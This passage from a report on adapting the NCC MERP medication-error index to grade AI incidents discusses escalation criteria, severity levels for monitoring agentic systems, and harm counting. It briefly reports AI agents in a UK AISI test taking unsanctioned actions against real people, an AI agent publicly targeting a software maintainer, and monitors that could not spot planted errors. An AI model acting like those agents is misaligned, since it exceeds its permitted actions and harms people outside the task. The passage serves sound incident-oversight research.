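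Hospitals use the index partly to decide how to respond to an error, but AI incident reporting has few rules of that kind. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) write that no operational criteria exist for deciding when a country should escalate an AI incident for international coordination. They propose a framework to provide such criteria.

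The problem is easier inside a single organisation. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four levels from MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard for system safety, and attaches a response to each. Heather Frase co-wrote both this paper and the CSET paper.

| Level | What the failure does | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Escalate at once and halt automated processing |
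| L2, critical | Produces materially wrong results or misses significant findings | A person reviews the case before anyone relies on the output |
| L3, marginal | Produces degraded but usable results | Periodic sampling and quality review |
| L4, negligible | Has minimal effect on operations | Automatic handling, or deferral |

The index does not prescribe responses. Users add their own, as Oregon did with its reporting rule for categories F to I. The bigger difference is that the index mostly grades what has already happened to a patient, while an L2 grade is meant to stop people from acting on a wrong result. Most of these levels describe what a failure does to the work, so monitoring software can assign them before anyone is harmed.

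Boston and colleagues tried the scheme in 220 runs of an AI system that processed synthetic audit documents. Fixed rules sent 243 L2 findings to people and left 10,210 L3 findings to automated monitoring. That would save reviewers a great deal of work, but the test is little evidence of whether the scheme catches the failures that matter. The monitors could not distinguish documents in which the team had planted errors from clean ones.

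## Where the index fits AI incidents and where it fails

An argument for grading AI incidents with the NCC MERP index could start from four premises:

1. Anyone who collects AI incidents has to decide which to investigate first, and one ordered scale makes that easier. The index has nine ordered categories.
2. Many incidents worth learning from harmed nobody. The index has a place for hazards (A) and for errors that did no harm (B to D).
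3. People can rarely prove that an AI system caused a harm. The index asks only whether an error "may have contributed" to it.
4. The people who file reports are often not specialists. The index comes with yes-or-no questions that lead them to a category.

The premise about causation has the most support. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without it. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, write that this can be impossible to know. A scale that required proof of causation would therefore leave many incidents ungraded. But the rater must still establish that an error happened.

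The premise about non-specialists has the least support. NCC MERP wrote the questions for health care professionals, and the raters in the main test of the index were also trained professionals, most of them pharmacists. *Standardising the Classification of Harm Associated with Medication Errors* (Gates, Baysari and colleagues, 2019) reports that even they found the category definitions confusing. The questions are simple to read, but answering them requires details of the harm, and the public reports behind most AI incident records may not give the number of people harmed, let alone whether any of them needed a longer hospital stay.

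### A translation from A to I

The table below replaces "medication error" with an error by an AI system or the people running it, and "patient" with any person. It is an illustration for testing the index's concepts, not a published scale. The example is an imaginary app that identifies mushrooms from photographs and mistakes a poisonous one for an edible one.

| Category | Translation | Example |
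|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could lead to an error | The app's reference photographs include mislabelled mushrooms, but nobody has yet received a wrong answer |
| B | An error occurred but reached nobody | The app gets a mushroom wrong, and a filter blocks the answer |
| C | The error reached a person and did no harm | The user reads the answer but leaves the mushroom in the wood |
| D | The person needed monitoring, or intervention to prevent harm | The user eats a slice, and doctors watch for symptoms that never come |
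| E | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed intervention | A doctor treats the user for an afternoon of vomiting |
| F | The error may have contributed to temporary harm that needed a hospital stay | The user spends two nights in hospital |
| G | The error may have contributed to permanent harm | The user's liver never fully recovers |
| H | The person needed intervention to sustain life | The user spends a day on a ventilator and recovers |
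| I | The error may have contributed to a death | The user dies |

The index works well here because the app made a clear mistake, it affected one person, and any injury was physical. Many AI incidents lack at least one of these features. Publishing a version reworded for AI incidents would also probably require NCC MERP's permission, because the council lets others reproduce the index only if they leave its text unchanged.

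### Misuse without an error

Suppose someone uses the same app to find a poisonous mushroom and feeds it to a relative, who dies. The app identified the mushroom correctly, so there was no error and the index has no grade for the death.

AI incident databases contain many cases like this. Paeth and colleagues note that theirs includes harm from systems that had no technical fault, such as malicious deepfakes. Some of the most serious incidents in a recent test also involved misuse. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, took ten incidents through eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The criteria cover:

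- whether AI was a causal factor
- whether the incident falls outside the framework's scope, as military uses may
- whether it calls for immediate escalation, for example because a developer lost control of a system
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- what kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale
- whether containing it requires international coordination
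- whether permanent damage in one country affects others
- whether a near miss revealed a weakness that other systems or countries share

An incident goes straight to "escalate" if it calls for immediate escalation, or if it reaches level 4 and spreads across borders. Less severe incidents can lead to an "alert" if they reveal a wider risk, and the framework discards the rest.

| Result | Incidents |
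|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; non-consensual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to report a violent user |

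Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. They did not use the NCC MERP index; this report assigns the category letters to their incidents as an illustration.

At least three of the five escalated incidents (the espionage, the deepfakes and the influence campaign) involved people using AI systems for harmful ends. The systems' failure to refuse could count as the error if the developer had forbidden such requests, but the grade would then depend on the developer's rules. An image generator that produces a sexualised picture of a real person makes an error only if its developer has banned such pictures, although the victim suffers the same harm either way.

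Another option is to drop the word "error", as Oregon and USC did when they adapted the index. The scale could then cover any event in which an AI system played a part. But category A would become very broad, because almost every capable system could play a part in some harm, and an editor would have to limit it to specific flaws or conditions.

The index can also grade an incident much higher than the escalation framework does. OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discard the case because AI was a possible means of detection and not part of the causal chain. The translated index counts omissions as errors that reach people. If OpenAI should have raised the alarm, its failure to do so may have contributed to any deaths, and the grade would be I. Neither result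 is clearly wrong, since the framework is used to decide whether countries need to coordinate, while the index is used to grade what happened to people after a mistake.

### People reached and kinds of harm

In a hospital, a wrong dose reaches the patient when somebody gives it. The equivalent moment is less clear for an AI system, because users often see a wrong answer before deciding whether to act on it. The translation counts an error as reaching the user when the user reads it. If the error counted as reaching the user only when they ate the mushroom, the case where the user left it in the wood would move from category C to category B. Either rule could work, but everyone using the scale would have to follow the same one.

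Some incidents have no identifiable victim. Paeth and colleagues describe a report that YouTube's recommendations showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. The videos reached many viewers, but it is unclear whether any of them were harmed, and if the damage was to political debate, no individual's outcome can represent it.

Other large incidents do have identifiable victims. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care. The index's treatment of omissions is useful here, because a benefit wrongly withheld from a family is comparable to a forgotten dose.

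Even when victims can be identified, the index would miss much of the harm because it covers only harm to body and mind. It could grade a parent's breakdown but not the family's debts, the discrimination or the separation itself. Widening the definition of harm would not be enough, because categories E, F and H depend on the care a person needed, and a family's finances have no obvious equivalent of a hospital stay or a ventilator. Someone would have to invent one and then decide, for example, whether bankruptcy is worse than a week in hospital.

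Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that any shared scale for deaths, distress and loss of dignity involves such value judgements. They add that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as casualties and property damage.

The index suits psychological harm better than its medical origin might suggest. Its definition of harm includes emotional and psychological function, and raters can check whether the person needed treatment. If a chatbot's error may have contributed to a temporary psychosis that put a user in hospital, the grade is F. In the stress test, by contrast, psychological distress and emotional dependence did not match the descriptions on the severity scale.

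### One death or a thousand

If the mushroom app gave the same wrong answer to a thousand people and all of them died, a single incident record for the whole episode would be graded I, the same as a record of one death. Hospitals mostly avoid this problem because they grade what happened to each patient, so a thousand deaths would produce a thousand separate I grades. But an AI incident database may record a whole series of harms as one incident.

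A separate report for each incident would be unmanageable. Users of Grok, a chatbot with an image generator, made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak of one episode. A full day at that rate would mean about 160,000 reports. Gomez and colleagues estimate that one image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole pattern reaches 4 or 5. Their framework therefore groups incidents with a shared cause before assessing severity.

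However, the paper is inconsistent about this result. It also states that the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any category of harm when assessed against the scale's written descriptions. They scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to combine those scores. Since the severity criterion requires at least a 4, the decision to escalate seems to depend more on the assessors' view of the whole episode than on the scale.

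Psychological harm presents the same inconsistency and a further difficulty. OpenAI disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT did not necessarily cause these, since some people would show such signs anyway. There are also reports of hospital admissions and deaths, which the index could grade one by one if they involved an error. But the wider pattern, which Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition", has no clear beginning or end and no single event to grade.

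Their own framework was built for separate events too. A harm that is always present in many countries would either trigger it permanently or never trigger it. They propose borrowing from banks, which monitor fraud losses and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. For chatbots, the trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm.

This would require continuous figures based on agreed definitions, but developers currently publish one-off studies. OpenAI measures risk factors for mental illness and Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", which overlap only partly. NCC MERP's warning about comparing hospitals that define errors differently would also apply to comparing developers.

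### Dangerous conduct that does no damage

The index grades only outcomes, so it can make a dangerous event look minor. In one of the stress-test incidents, security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which are credentials that let software use an account. Gomez and colleagues rated the realised severity at 2 to 3 and the potential severity at 4 to 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. The translated index would probably grade the incident C because it caused no known injury to anyone's health.

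The same problem arises when the concern is an AI system's conduct. In July 2026, AI agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test. AISI reports no real-world harm but still calls it a serious incident (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

The translation would grade it no higher than D. AISI also assessed each event's potential to cause harm, according to its *Incident Report*. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) moves further from outcome grading by making misaligned behaviour itself the subject of a report.

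It is reasonable to expect luck to even out in a hospital system with tens of thousands of reports a year. If tenfold overdoses are dangerous, some will eventually appear in categories F to I, even if most patients escape unharmed. This defence of the index is weaker for AI systems, which change quickly and may do something dangerous only a few times before the consequences are severe.

### What each repair would cost

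Adding a second grade for potential severity would mostly solve the problem of lucky outcomes. Gates and colleagues propose separate 0-to-4 scales for actual and potential harm from medication errors. They recommend that a panel of at least three people from several professions judge potential harm, meaning the harm an error would be expected to cause a patient if nobody caught it. Such panels would be slow and would often disagree, as in the hospital studies.

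This judgement would be harder for AI incidents. The potential harm from an exposed database, for example, depends on who finds it, and a panel that imagines a teenager will choose a different grade from one that imagines a criminal gang. Panels would need to agree on the scenario as well as the scale.

Adding a count of the people affected would distinguish one death from a thousand. This is the simplest addition when the number is known, but often it isn't. Even with a count, someone must still decide whether one category I harm is worse than 10,000 category E harms. Fixed thresholds settle such questions but can miss harmful incidents. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that a cyber breach affecting 10,000 users and causing documented psychological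 harm could fall below both.

Grouping incidents with a shared cause would stop a database from treating one fault as thousands of unrelated events. European financial regulation already requires firms to combine IT incidents that have the same root cause. The AI Incident Database has proposed a similar category, the "variant", for incidents that involve the same systems, causes and kind of harm as a known incident.

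Finding the cause is difficult. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of accidents involving the same model of self-driving car often lack the technical details needed to tell the accidents apart. Editors also have to decide how large a group should be. The Dutch scandal, for example, could count as one incident or as one per family. The database would then need a rule for grading each group.

Separate scales for each type of harm, as in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, would cover debts and lost rights but would not produce the single ranking that made the index attractive. They can also understate the severity of incidents like the deepfakes, which did moderate harm in several categories.

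Some of these difficulties may be unavoidable. Jabin, in *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (2026), argues that classification inherently simplifies events, and that extra categories "redistribute rather than eliminate" its limits. In Jabin's example, a hospital computer lets a doctor enter the same prescription twice. Staff could classify this as a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow problem or a software fault, although it arose from several of these together. If other wards use the same software, the reporting system may record each duplicate separately without showing their common cause.

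Jabin's article is a viewpoint without new data, and it does not show that every limit matters equally. A count of people affected would still add information that the letter leaves out. But his argument does apply to the repairs. For example, a grade for potential severity depends less on luck but requires more guesswork. He also does not expect language models to remove the problem, because they may sort reports faster and more consistently but still have to put them into categories.

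He recommends that hospitals not stop classifying incidents but read the categories alongside methods that preserve more of the context, such as narrative analysis. At Blue Mountain, for example, someone had to watch the nurses to explain the barcode near misses.
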